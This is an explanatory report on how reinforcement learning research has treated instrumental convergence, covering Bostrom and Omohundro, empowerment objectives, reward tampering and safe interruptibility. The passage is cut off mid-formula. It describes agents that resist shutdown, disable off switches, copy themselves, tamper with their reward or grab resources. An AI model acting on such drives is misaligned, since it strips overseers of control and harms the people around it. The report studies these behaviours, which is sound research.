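# How mainstream reinforcement learning researchers have engaged with instrumental convergence worries

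## What is instrumental convergence, and why does it concern reinforcement learning?

Instrumental convergence is the claim that agents with very different final goals, meaning the things they pursue for their own sake, have reason to seek the same means, such as staying switched on and gaining resources. The claim took its present form between 2007 and 2012, in papers by the computer scientist Steve Omohundro and the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom. It has since become one of the main reasons to think that a very capable AI system could do great harm even if its designers gave it a harmless task.

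Reinforcement learning (RL) is a branch of machine learning that trains an agent by trial and error to maximise a numerical reward over time. It produced the programs that beat the best human players at Go, and AI companies now use it to train language models on problems with checkable answers. Claims about how goal-maximising agents tend to behave are therefore partly claims about the agents that RL tends to produce. Since about 2010, RL researchers have sometimes treated open-ended, resource-acquiring optimisation as an ability to build and sometimes as a hazard.

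### How an RL agent works

At each step of an RL task, the agent observes the state of its environment and picks an action. The environment then returns a new state and a numerical reward. The standard model of such a task is the Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, and the rewards. "Markov" means that the current state contains all the information from the past that matters for the future.

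A policy is a rule that says which action the agent takes in each state. To compare policies, researchers use the return, the sum of future rewards, usually with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that sets how much later rewards count:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

When the discount factor γ is 0, only the next reward matters. A steady reward of 1 per step gives a return of 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 at γ = 0.9 and 100 at γ = 0.99. An optimal policy has the highest expected return from every starting state.

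Some tasks are episodic, like chess, where each game ends and the next starts afresh. Others are continuing, like controlling a chemical plant, and in these the discount factor also keeps the sum of rewards finite. In an episodic task, the rewards determine whether an optimal policy reaches the end quickly or delays it. A maze robot that loses a point at every step should get out as fast as it can, while a robot that earns a point for every step it keeps a pole upright should carry on for as long as possible.

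A common example in RL teaching is a robot that collects empty cans in an office, and a simplified version shows what an instrumental goal is. The robot earns 1 for each can and 0 for everything else. With a full battery, it finds one can per step, which leaves the battery low. With a low battery, it can either search again, finding one more can and then shutting down permanently, or spend a step recharging to full and earn nothing. Starting from a low battery, searching gives a return of exactly 1, while recharging every time gives γ + γ³ + γ⁵ + … = γ/(1 − γ²), where γ is the discount factor. At γ = 0.9 this is about 4.7, so the optimal policy recharges, even though the robot is rewarded only for cans. At γ = 0.5 it is about 0.67, so the optimal policy searches until the battery dies. Recharging becomes optimal when γ rises above about 0.62.

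If an office worker instead put the robot back with a full battery as soon as it died, searching would be the better choice at every discount factor. The robot would never visit the charger, even though its goal is the same as before. Whether self-preservation helps an agent achieve its goal therefore depends on the environment and the horizon as well as on the goal.

### The thesis in its original wording

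Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would show certain "drives", meaning "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". The paper came out in February 2008 in the proceedings of the first conference on artificial general intelligence. Omohundro expected such systems to model and improve themselves, turn their goals into an explicit utility function (a numerical score for outcomes) and act to maximise it. He also expected them to guard that function against change and their measurement of it against corruption, protect themselves from harm, and acquire resources and use them efficiently.

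In *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a ten-minute presentation from March 2008, Omohundro (2009) gave the example of a chess robot. He predicted that without very careful design, the robot would fight any attempt to unplug it, break into other machines to copy itself, and steal resources. The argument did not depend on whether the system ran on neural networks, theorem provers or genetic algorithms.

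In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) named instrumental convergence and gave the wording that later writers quote. He argued that several instrumental values are convergent because attaining them would raise an agent's chance of reaching its goal "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations", so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He avoided the word "drive" because it suggests a psychological tug. People file tax returns for good instrumental reasons, for example, but we don't say they have a drive to do so. Bostrom also proposed the orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. If both theses are right, we can't count on a sufficiently intelligent machine to drop a foolish goal by itself.

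Bostrom listed five convergent instrumental goals and attached conditions to each, but later retellings often leave out the conditions. The table sets his list beside the one-line chess versions in Omohundro's *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016).

| Means | Chess-robot version (Omohundro) | Where the reason weakens (Bostrom) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Self-preservation | A robot that is off plays no chess | The goal does not reach into the future, or the agent can copy itself and needs no particular copy |
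| Keeping the same final goal | A robot with a new goal plays less chess | Others will deal only with an agent that visibly adopts a new goal, or storing the old one costs too much |
| Cognitive enhancement | Better algorithms mean better chess | The agent has reliable expert advice, or the improvement costs more than it brings |
| Better technology | No separate entry | The agent will never use it, or the costs of development and learning outweigh the gain |
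| Resources | More resources mean better chess | The agent cannot gather or use them cheaply, or rivals already hold them |

Bostrom went furthest on resource acquisition. He suggested that an agent whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips might keep acquiring material to check and recheck the count, as long as the extra checks took nothing away from anything it valued more. He also did not expect discounting to halt an agent's expansion into space. Discounting shrinks the value of resources gained in the distant future, but it shrinks the value of what the agent gives up to send the next probe by the same factor, up to a constant. That constant decides the can robot's case, because the robot gives something up one step before it gains anything, and at γ = 0.5 that delay is enough to make the investment a bad one. Bostrom allowed for this elsewhere in the paper, where he listed very heavy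 discounting among the reasons an agent might not develop a technology.

### Three claims under one name

David Thorstad, a philosopher and a critic of the argument, noticed that Bostrom's sentence contains an inference. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separated what the sentence runs together and added the further claim that the case for existential risk requires:

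- **Usefulness.** Certain means would help with most final goals in most situations.
- **Pursuit.** A wide range of agents, including the ones people actually train, are likely to go after those means.
- **Catastrophe.** They are likely to do so to a degree that, if they succeeded, would permanently disempower humanity.

Usefulness is the easiest to grant, at least for a plain case like staying in operation. For power in general, philosophers still disagree.

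It is harder to show that an agent will pursue whatever is useful to it, because agents usually have more than one goal. Thorstad points out that money would help him with many things, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) similarly argues that even if survival helps an agent achieve a goal, we cannot conclude that the agent is likely to pursue survival without knowing what else it values and how much. Assuming that the agent places no final value on human welfare would repair the inference, but that assumption needs its own defence.

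An RL agent that truly maximises a single reward gives no weight to anything else. If its designers left human welfare out of the reward, welfare counts only where it happens to affect the reward, and the comparison with a decent person who passes a bank becomes much less convincing. Thorstad replies that designers no longer need to write goals as crude formulas, since language models understand what people mean. He asked GPT-4o whether it would give every living person a tumour to cure cancer faster, and it refused. A refusal in a chat is weak evidence about how an agent would act after long training on a badly chosen reward, though it does count against the picture of a machine that takes every instruction literally.

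The catastrophe claim needs two further premises, which Tarsney (2025) lists in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*: that developers cannot be confident, before they release an agent, that they have trained out a default tendency to seek power, and that an agent with superhuman abilities and such a tendency would endanger humanity. Tarsney defends a version of the usefulness claim for power and is unsure about the rest. One can consistently accept the usefulness claim as close to a truism and reject the catastrophe claim. Much of the apparent disagreement between RL researchers and their critics arises because one side attacks the catastrophe claim while the other defends the usefulness claim.

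### Why RL is the natural test case

Omohundro's original argument relied on a weak assumption, that advanced systems would become maximisers of expected utility because any other agent can be exploited. For example, someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will drive in circles and waste fuel. In *AI prediction case study 5*, Stuart Armstrong, Kaj Sotala and Seán ÓhÉigeartaigh thought it nearly certain that an AI could develop Omohundro's drives, but saw no proof that it very likely would. They wrote that an agent exploitable in theory may lose little in practice, and that an agent that is not yet a maximiser might judge it dangerous to become one.

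In RL, designers specify the quantity to maximise, and the learning algorithm pushes the policy towards more of it. A discount factor near 1 gives the agent a long horizon. The agent's actions also change the state it will face next, so a policy can earn more reward overall by giving some up now for a better position later, as the can robot does when it recharges. Designers rely on this. They reward a chess program for winning, not for capturing pieces, and let it learn which intermediate aims help it win.

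In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) framed the dispute as one about RL agents. They wrote that some researchers speculate that intelligent RL agents would have incentives to seek resources and power, while others object that this attributes human instincts to machines. Omohundro had met the same objection years earlier, and angry members of his lecture audiences had shouted at him. Turner and colleagues proved theorems about optimal policies in MDPs and left extending them to the policies that real systems learn for future work.

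That gap is wide. Nobody can compute an optimal policy for large problems (backgammon alone has around 10²⁰ states), so RL methods approximate one with policies that work well in the situations training covers. An agent that never came near its off switch during training has had no chance to learn what the switch does. The MDP can also make the behaviour impossible. A chess program whose only actions are legal moves cannot guard its power cable, however strongly it plays, because its MDP includes neither the cable nor any way to guard it. Omohundro's robot, by contrast, is dangerous because it acts in the physical world and can reason about it. Finally, training uses reward to shape a policy, and the resulting policy may follow habits that earned reward in training without containing any plan to maximise it.

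Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026), in *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, looked for instrumental convergence in the training of a language model. They reasoned that RL was where to expect it, if it appeared at all, because RL is the first stage after pre-training that directly optimises behaviour against an objective. They took 16 saved versions of OLMo-3-7B-Think, an open model with 7 billion parameters, and gave each the same 76 prompts on topics such as evading shutdown, self-copying and hiding unwanted behaviour. GPT-4o judged whether the answers showed reasoning of that kind. The share that did was 25.0% after training on example answers, 38.2% after a round of preference training, 46.1% at step 200 of RL, and 11.8% at the end.

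The late fall looks real, because 13 prompts drew such reasoning from the starting model but not the final one, and only 3 did the reverse. The early rise is more doubtful. Most of it came before RL began, and the peak appears in only one saved version; the neighbouring versions, at steps 175 and 275, were lower, at 34.2% and 38.2%. A second judge model agreed with GPT-4o on only 55% of the answers at the peak. The test also cut off every answer at 1,024 tokens, and a model trained to reason at length may reach that limit before it reaches a conclusion. Even so, more reward maximisation went together with less talk of self-preservation in this model, which is some evidence against the view that RL automatically produces such behaviour. This is weak evidence about agents that pursue a task for weeks in the open world, because this model's rewards came from checks on single answers and the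 test scored its writing rather than its actions.

### Who counts as a mainstream RL researcher

In this report, a mainstream RL researcher is someone known chiefly for RL methods, textbooks or systems. Clear examples are Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto, who wrote the field's standard textbook, and David Silver, who led the AlphaGo project at DeepMind. The term excludes people who came to RL mainly because they worried about advanced AI, however good their RL papers are. Counting them would make it trivial to show that "RL researchers" share the worry, since they joined the field because of it.

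Three researchers are borderline cases of mainstream RL researchers. Stuart Russell of Berkeley co-wrote the most widely used general textbook on AI and did early work on inferring rewards from behaviour, but he is now better known for warning about instrumental convergence and for the coffee-fetching robot he uses to explain it. Marcus Hutter devised AIXI, a mathematical model of a reward-maximising agent for any computable environment, though no real computer can run it. His work is in the most abstract part of RL theory, and several of his students went on to AI safety. Yann LeCun is known for his work in deep learning and has argued for years that RL should play only a small part in building intelligent machines. All three have shaped the debate, but Russell's alarm and LeCun's scorn are equally weak evidence of whether the RL field has accepted the worry.

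## Have researchers built agents to seek control on purpose?

Yes, some researchers in RL, artificial life and robotics have built such agents for more than twenty years, though mostly in very small simulated worlds. They made novelty, skill and control over the environment objectives in their own right. Ordinary RL needs someone to write a reward for every task, and when rewards are rare, an agent may wander for a long time without learning anything. They hoped a general drive that worked in any environment would give the agent something useful to learn in the meantime.

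An agent built to seek control can't show whether control emerges as a means to other goals, because its designers made control the goal. Their reasons are more informative, because they chose control expecting it to help with almost any task. This is the same usefulness claim that underlies the worry about instrumental convergence, but treated as a benefit.

### Rewarding surprise

Chentanez, Barto and Singh (2004) gave an early example from the centre of the field in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*. Their agent had intrinsic motivation, meaning that it generated some of its reward internally, for example for novelty or control. They put it in a simulated playroom with a light switch, a ball, a bell, two blocks that turned music on and off, and a toy monkey. The monkey cried out only when the room was dark, the music was on and the bell rang. Making it cry out from scratch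 took 14 steps, including turning the light on to find the right block and then off again.

The designers hard-wired the agent to treat changes in light and sound as notable. The first time such a change happened, the agent started a new reusable skill (an "option" in RL) for causing it again, and a model that predicted when the skill would succeed. The intrinsic reward was a constant times 1 − p, where p was the probability the model had given the event. A complete surprise earned the full amount, and an event predicted with 90% probability earned a tenth of it. So the agent practised with the light switch until the reward faded, got "bored" (the paper's word), and moved on to harder things.

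The agent learned simple skills first and built complex ones out of them. When the only outside reward was for making the monkey cry out, agents with intrinsic reward learned the task much faster than agents without it, averaged over 100 runs. Chentanez and colleagues argued that an agent should acquire broad competence before it knows which problems it will face, because the same skills will be useful for many of them. They did not discuss danger, and a task involving a toy monkey gave them little reason to. Reward for surprise also runs out as the agent learns, so the agent has no lasting reason to maintain any particular state of the world.

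### Rewarding control

Empowerment has no such limit. It measures, in bits, how much an agent's actions can influence what it will later observe, so an agent that maximises it goes on earning reward for as long as it keeps its influence. Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv of the University of Hertfordshire proposed it in *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered* (2005). They had noticed that an Othello player does better with more available moves, that a high-ranking chimpanzee has more choice of mates, and that a person with money can do more things. They advised anyone without a particular plan to go after "higher status, more power, money and control", and they wanted to make empowerment a utility function. In a paper published three years later, Omohundro listed a very similar goal, acquiring resources, among the drives that designers would have to counteract.

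The measure treats acting as sending a message. The agent sends a sequence of n actions, the environment garbles it to some degree, and the agent's sensor picks up whatever is left n steps later. Information theory has a standard measure of how much a channel can carry, called channel capacity, and empowerment is the capacity of the channel from the actions to the later observation:

E(s) = max I(A; S′), over all distributions p(a)

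I(A; S′) = Σ p(a) p(s′|a) log₂ [p(s′|a) / p(s′)]

Here s is the agent's present state, a is a sequence of n actions, s′ is the sensor reading n steps later, and p(s′) is the overall probability of that reading. The sum over all action sequences and readings is the mutual information, which is the average number of bits of information the reading provides about the actions. Taking the maximum over p(a) makes empowerment a measure of what the agent could do from state s, regardless of what it actually does. Empowerment is zero if a hundred actions all lead to the same reading, and 1 bit if the agent can reliably bring about either of two readings.

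When each action has only one possible outcome, the formula simplifies. The only uncertainty about the reading then comes from the choice of actions, and it is greatest when all reachable readings are equally likely. Empowerment is therefore log₂ of the number of distinguishable states the agent can reach.

For example, an agent on a square grid might be able to move in four directions or stay put, with a sensor that reports its position. On open floor it can be in any of five cells after one step, so its one-step empowerment is log₂ 5, or about 2.32 bits. In a corner, walls block two of the moves, so it can be in only three cells and its empowerment is log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. Once the agent is off, every action has the same result, so its empowerment is log₂ 1, or zero.

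| Position | Outcomes after 1 step | Empowerment (bits) | Outcomes after 5 steps | Empowerment (bits) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Open floor | 5 | 2.32 | 61 | 5.93 |
| Against one wall | 4 | 2.00 | 36 | 5.17 |
| Corner | 3 | 1.58 | 21 | 4.39 |
| Switched off | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

An agent that maximises empowerment moves out of corners. Its objective also makes it avoid shutdown, even if nobody adds a penalty for being off or gives it a goal that shutdown would block. Klyubin and colleagues made the same point in a footnote about predators, noting that if all actions have the same effect once the agent is dead, its empowerment drops to zero. As with the can robot, this holds only if the agent's model includes the off switch and the shutdown falls within the n steps and lasts until the end of them.

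A person who might use the switch also lowers the agent's empowerment. Suppose someone standing nearby will turn the agent off during the next step with probability p, whatever the agent does. The agent's one-step empowerment on open floor falls to (1 − p) × 2.32 bits, because its choice of action has no effect a fraction p of the time. When p is above about 0.32, the agent has more empowerment in a corner out of that person's reach.

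Movable objects work like resources. Klyubin and colleagues put a box on the grid and calculated five-step empowerment around it. A fixed box lowered a nearby agent's empowerment by up to 0.07 bits by blocking some of its paths. A box that the agent could push raised it from 5.93 to as much as 7.79 bits, because each final position of the box counted as a separate outcome. The gain disappeared when the sensor did not register the box, since empowerment measures only the influence an agent can perceive.

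In a companion paper, *Empowerment* (2005), they pointed out that an agent can gain control by going where it has more influence or by changing its own sensors and actuators. They tested the second method with an evolutionary algorithm on a grid with a signal source in the middle. With a sensor that had 16 possible readings, control could not exceed log₂ 16 = 4 bits, and near the source evolution reached that limit with four actions. Further out, where the agent could not move far enough to change its readings much, evolution kept only two or three actions, because any more would have added too little control to outweigh a small penalty on each. Survival, useful objects and better equipment, which Bostrom derived as means to other ends, all follow from one formula, but neither of the 2005 papers treats that as a hazard.

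### Empowerment from pixels

Researchers could calculate empowerment exactly only in small environments. The standard method, the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm, works through every action sequence and every state, so with N actions, a horizon of K steps and S states, the computation grows as N^K × S². Even a black-and-white image of 20 by 20 pixels has 2⁴⁰⁰ possible states.

Mohamed and Rezende (2015), in *Variational Information Maximisation for Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, found a way round this at Google DeepMind. They trained a neural network to look at a starting state and an end state and guess which actions had led from one to the other. If the outcome gives the actions away, the actions must have had influence. The mathematics behind this is a lower bound:

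I(A; S′) ≥ H(A) + average of log q(a | s, s′)

H(A) is the entropy of the actions, a measure of how varied they are, and q is the probability the network assigns to the actions the agent took. The right-hand side equals the true mutual information when the network's probabilities are correct. The method needs samples of what happened but no model of how the world works. Another network shifts the agent's trial actions towards sequences with recognisable results. Training also produces a function that estimates the empowerment of any state directly from the image.

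In rooms with at most 400 states, the estimates peaked in the same places as the exact calculation, which were the middle of a single room and near the doors when there were two rooms. Mohamed and Rezende then tried worlds that the exact method could not handle. When the room had a locked door, the values were highest around the key until the agent picked it up, and near the door afterwards. The agent walled itself off with bricks in a maze filling with lava and learned to escape a predator in a simple 3D simulation, though no designer had rewarded it for any of this behaviour.

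They correctly presented the escape as evidence that the method worked. The agents looked only five steps ahead and picked one action at a time, so they had no long-term plan for survival. But the paper suggested using a standard RL planning method to maximise empowerment over the long run. Ten years after the Hertfordshire papers, a leading laboratory could use ordinary deep-learning tools to train agents to seek control.

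### Giving the control to the human

The Hertfordshire group's own work showed that an agent seeking empowerment may avoid people who can stop it. In *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics*, Salge and Polani (2017) simulated a robot with a safety cut-out that stopped it whenever it came too close to a human. The robot's empowerment was zero when it was that close, so a robot that maximised its own empowerment would keep away from people. Salge and other colleagues had also built a computer-controlled companion for a dungeon game, which avoided standing in front of the human player because the player might shoot it. They reduced this behaviour by having the companion assume that the player would never kill it, which changed the companion's beliefs but not its objective.

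Salge and Polani proposed that a robot should maximise a mixture of three quantities:

- **Robot empowerment**, the robot's influence over what it will itself observe, which keeps it in working order.
- **Human empowerment**, the human's influence over what the human will observe. In one simulation a laser barred the human's way but could not hurt the robot, and the best place for the robot was in the beam.
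- **Transfer empowerment**, the human's influence over what the robot will observe, which keeps the robot within reach and makes it worthwhile to respond predictably.

Salge and Polani preferred to measure transfer empowerment from human to robot because one agent's control over something shared limits the other's. In their simulation, the human gained control of the robot's position exactly where the robot lost it. But there is no obvious way to weight the different kinds of empowerment against each other. When enemies attacked both the player and the companion in the dungeon game, the companion first saved itself, letting the player take a minor hit, and then killed the attackers. Salge and Polani thought a player might well accept this, since losing a life point is less bad than losing the companion.

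Salge and Polani also conjectured that the mixture might be unnecessary, because a robot that maximised only human empowerment over a long enough horizon could work out that it had to stay functional to protect people later. This is Omohundro's argument about the chess robot, with human empowerment as the goal instead of chess, and they presented it as an advantage of the scheme. It also means that the robot still has a reason to stay on when the control it seeks is for the human. That reason depends on the robot's own estimate of how useful it will be, which is reassuring only if the estimate is good. Salge and Polani warned that with a short horizon the measure misses the later benefits of restrictions such as environmental laws.

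Prominent RL researchers then took up the idea, mainly to get around a technical problem. Assistants usually have to infer what a person wants, and they can infer it wrongly. In *AvE*, Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), including the Berkeley roboticists Pieter Abbeel and Anca Dragan, added a measure of human empowerment to RL so that the assistant could help without guessing the person's goal. For example, a robot can open doors for someone without knowing which room they are heading for. The researchers tested the method with real users and said nobody had done so successfully before. As they expected, it did not beat an assistant that was told the goal.

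*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (Myers, Ellis and colleagues, 2024) uses a variant called effective empowerment, the mutual information between the actions a human actually takes and the states that follow. It drops the maximum from the original formula, so it measures the influence a person actually exerts rather than the influence they could exert. The paper estimates it from learned representations of which states tend to follow which.

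*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) applied the approach to assistants that complete text and code. Its method, Empower, needs only existing samples of human writing. A language model scores how predictable the next stretch of text is, and the assistant learns to write the longest stretch whose total probability stays above a threshold. Predictable text, such as boilerplate code, involves little choice, so the human loses almost nothing by handing it over. Where the text becomes hard to predict, the assistant stops and leaves the decision to the human. An assistant trained this way helps partly by doing less, unlike an agent that gathers influence on its user's behalf.

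The original use of empowerment has carried over as well. Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, measured how much a language agent's own actions shape what happens next, and proposed the result as a proxy for capability. Their reason is that if rewards are spread evenly over outcomes, an agent that steers the future more strongly can expect more reward. That is the usefulness claim once again, here as the justification for a benchmark. (Turner and colleagues use a different yardstick for power, based on the reward an agent could achieve across many goals.)

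### One person's control at another's expense

Kleiman-Weiner also worked on *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025), which objected that earlier work had mostly studied one assistant and one human, while real assistants act among other people. The researchers built 5-by-5 grid worlds with walls and boxes, each containing a user, a bystander and an assistant. The user and the bystander walked to goals that reappeared elsewhere once reached. The researchers used RL to train the assistant either to maximise the user's effective empowerment over three steps or to infer the user's goal and help with it. They counted the bystander as disempowered if its effective empowerment ended up lower than with an assistant that acted at random.

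They generated 100 layouts for each of four levels of ability. The table gives the share of layouts in which the bystander lost influence.

| What the assistant could do | Maximising the user's empowerment | Inferring the user's goal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Push adjacent boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull adjacent boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

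Sometimes the assistant stayed on the bystander's goal. In one layout, the bystander started trapped in a corner, and the assistant never moved the box blocking its way out because the user had no use for that corner. The goal-inferring assistant repeatedly froze the bystander whenever the bystander tried to move near the user.

Rates around one half are hard to interpret, because an assistant with no systematic effect on bystanders would also leave them worse off than the random baseline in many layouts. The contrast in the last row is much firmer. With the same layouts and abilities, one objective led to disempowerment in 27% of cases and the other in 96%. Yang and colleagues suggest that the goal-inferring assistant treated the bystander's movements as noise to be removed, while the calculation of the user's empowerment already assumed that the bystander moved at random. If so, the 27%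 figure is largely due to a modelling choice. Under the empowerment objective, the rate fell once the assistant could move any box, so more ability did not always mean more harm.

The obvious remedy is to maximise the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. Yang and colleagues tried it on a further 110 layouts, in 106 of which the user-only version had disempowered the bystander. The joint objective raised the bystander's empowerment in 52% of those and made no significant difference in the rest, but the user earned significantly less reward. Nobody knows how much weight to give each person's empowerment, and an assistant in a crowd would need to know what every bystander is able to do. The grids are tiny and their bystanders never adapt or resist, so the percentages are weak evidence about real offices or hospitals. The conflict itself is not specific to the grids, because two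 people cannot both have full control of the same door. Yang and colleagues also connect two literatures that had developed separately, citing Turner and colleagues' theorems on power-seeking alongside work on empowerment as an objective, and they treat a loss of human influence as a safety problem.

### Open-ended search

An empowerment maximiser has a fixed quantity to maximise, but research on open-endedness, the search for systems that keep producing new and learnable behaviour, often has no fixed target. It takes biological evolution as its model. In Tierra, an artificial-life system from the early 1990s, self-copying programs competed for space in a computer's memory, and parasites evolved, followed by parasites of the parasites. Selection favoured programs that survived and copied themselves, though none of them needed to reason about survival. Machine-learning researchers have since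 become interested in using such searches to invent learning algorithms and, most ambitiously, general intelligence.

In *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*, a paper from Uber's AI laboratory, Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020) addressed the hazard directly and cited both Omohundro and Bostrom. They described a tension between creativity and control. The designer of an ordinary RL system specifies what the agent should achieve, while the designer of an open-ended search sets up incentives and an environment, more like the regulator of an economy. The agents that emerge may pursue something other than what those incentives reward. Evolution, for instance, selected for reproduction but produced people who want sex and use birth control.

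This led Ecoffet and colleagues to the unusual suggestion that perhaps designers should sometimes want agents to go beyond the incentives that produced them. Safety research tries to get the objective right because the paperclip argument assumes an optimiser tied to one objective. But much of what people value, such as art and justice, exists because humans did not stick to evolution's objective. Humans, however, judge evolution's failure of control as the ones who benefited from it. People who ran an open-ended search would be in evolution's position, and an agent that outgrew its incentives might have no more regard for their wishes than people have for reproductive fitness. Ecoffet and colleagues acknowledged that this was unresolved, writing that safety may depend on whether the resulting agents share human values or respect the moral worth of humans.

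Their evidence from biology is mixed. Breeders produced tame foxes in only 30 generations, which suggests that people can reshape the products of an open-ended process afterwards. But cane toads devastated wildlife in Australia and did not solve the problem they were brought in to solve. They proposed experiments such as splitting one search into several copies with different random seeds to see how far the results diverge, or collecting as many new robot behaviours as possible without ever trying one that crashes into a wall. They offered "few confident recommendations".

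Four years later, Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024) set out a more ambitious aim in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, a position paper from Google DeepMind. They defined a system as open-ended if it keeps producing things that are new to an observer and that the observer can learn from. They argued that any superhuman intelligence must have this property, and that researchers could now build open-ended systems on top of large pre-trained models. They closed with the safety implications and called the subject "increasingly fertile and safety-critical". Unlike the papers of 2004 and 2005, this one treated safety as part of the research programme it urged, but it presented the hazard as something to study alongside the work, not as a reason to hold it back.

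*Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI* (2025) reverses that order, putting safety before deployment. It takes up the tension that Ecoffet and colleagues described and argues that guidance that suits a system at one stage may stop working later, so someone has to keep updating it. It also argues that alignment becomes a different problem, because the usual methods assume an objective that humans have written down, while an open-ended system's objectives can change throughout its life. That would weaken one of Bostrom's five reasons, since a system whose goals keep changing is evidently not protecting them. It would weaken the others much less, because the system will probably have more success at whatever it later pursues if it is still running and has resources.

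## How did shutdown and reward tampering become reinforcement learning problems?

Between 2011 and 2017, a few theorists turned worries about shutdown and reward tampering into RL problems by including the off switch and the reward sensor in the agent's environment. A chess program's MDP normally leaves out the computer's power cable. If a model includes that cable, or the wire that carries the reward, researchers can work out what an optimal agent would do with it and whether a particular learning algorithm would learn to do the same. The answers depended on details that the informal arguments had left open, such as how much the person at the switch knows and how the agent's software records a forced stop.

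### Agents that control their own inputs

In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Ring and Orseau gave idealised agents modelled on Hutter's AIXI a "delusion box". The box sits between the world and the agent's sensors and rewrites whatever passes through, using a program the agent supplies. It represents any real shortcut of this kind, such as reprogramming the hardware that delivers reward. Researchers now call this reward tampering, which means interfering with the process that produces or delivers the reward. The older name is wireheading, after experiments in which rats stimulated their own brains through electrodes.

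An RL agent receives its reward as part of its observation, so if a box displays that reward, the agent can set it to show the maximum, 1, at every step. Suppose the agent believes with probability P that it has such a box, and that it would otherwise earn r̄ per step. Its expected reward per step is at least P if it uses the box and at most P × r̄ + (1 − P) if it doesn't, assuming full reward if there is no box. Using the box therefore has the higher expected reward once P exceeds 1/(2 − r̄), or about 0.71 for an agent that would earn 0.6 per step without using it.

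Ring and Orseau argued that agents built to reach a goal or to predict their inputs would use the box too. Only an agent built to gain knowledge would avoid relying on it, because observations it has faked teach it nothing. Ring and Orseau then let the environment overwrite the agent's code. An RL agent with the box already has maximum reward and can lose it only if its code changes, so its best policy became the same as that of an agent whose sole aim is to keep its code intact. Self-preservation, which Omohundro had derived from the goal of winning at chess, now followed from the standard RL objective.

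The survival result covers a special case in which the only alternative program is useless, and Ring and Orseau called their results "statements" backed by "arguments". Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, noted that these arguments were not complete proofs. He proposed defining an agent's utility over its model of the world instead of its observations, so that it would gain nothing by faking an observation. This requires an accurate model. In *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, he replied that an agent without one would fail in much simpler ways, like a person who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer. However, his proposal gives up the standard RL set-up, in which the reward is a number that arrives from outside.

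### What *Concrete Problems* kept and dropped

These papers circulated mainly among people interested in artificial general intelligence. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) brought part of the subject to the large machine-learning laboratories. Amodei, Olah and their colleagues worked at Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley, and one of them, John Schulman, was a leading designer of RL algorithms. They described five problems using an imaginary cleaning robot. The robot might knock over a vase to save time (side effects), close its eyes so that it sees no mess (reward hacking), or try putting a wet mop in a socket (unsafe exploration). It might also go wrong because people can't check its work often enough, or because it trained in an office and now works in a factory.

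Reward tampering remained a concern when it was restated as a reinforcement learning problem. Amodei and colleagues noted that something physical always has to compute the reward, so an agent with a broad enough range of actions could interfere with it. They were particularly concerned about cases where a person supplies the reward, because the agent then has an incentive to coerce or harm that person. They suggested building more natural versions of Ring and Orseau's delusion box as an experiment.

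Some of the worry about power also survived. Amodei and colleagues considered penalising empowerment, which other researchers had been maximising, but saw that a simple penalty would fail. A button that cuts the electricity to a million homes counts for only one bit of empowerment, and a penalised agent might smash a vase to remove its option of smashing it later.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" set superintelligence aside on the grounds that extreme scenarios led to speculative and imprecise discussion. It has no section on self-preservation or resource acquisition, and mentions shutdown only in an aside. It described the institutes that had raised these issues as a "futurist community" that had not focused much on modern machine learning. None of its five problems depends on agents with different goals converging on the same means, so a researcher could work on any of them while thinking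 Bostrom was wrong. That probably helped the agenda spread, and one of the problems, safe exploration, already had an established literature in constrained "safe RL".

### Safe interruptibility

*Safely Interruptible Agents*, published the same month, dealt with shutdown. Laurent Orseau, who had moved to Google DeepMind, wrote it with Stuart Armstrong, who worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), two of the "futurist" organisations. The paper describes a hypothetical warehouse robot that gets more reward for carrying in boxes from outside than for sorting boxes indoors. Half the time it rains, and a person has to shut the robot down and carry it inside. These interruptions bias what the robot learns, so it comes to expect less reward from going out and stays in. A robot that could reach its own off switch might learn to disable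 it.

"Safely Interruptible Agents" treats an interruption as a temporary replacement of the agent's policy, not as an event in its environment. The learning algorithm then processes the interruption as if the agent had decided to stop. An agent is safely interruptible if, however often people interrupt it during learning, it eventually behaves as well as it would if nobody were ever going to interrupt it again.

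Whether an algorithm meets this requirement can depend on a single term. Q-learning and Sarsa, two standard RL algorithms, both keep a table of values Q(s, a), which estimate the return from taking action a in state s. After each step, they move the relevant entry towards a target made of the reward r plus the discounted value of the next state s′:

Q-learning target: r + γ × (the highest Q(s′, a′) over all actions a′)

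Sarsa target: r + γ × Q(s′, a′), where a′ is the action actually taken next

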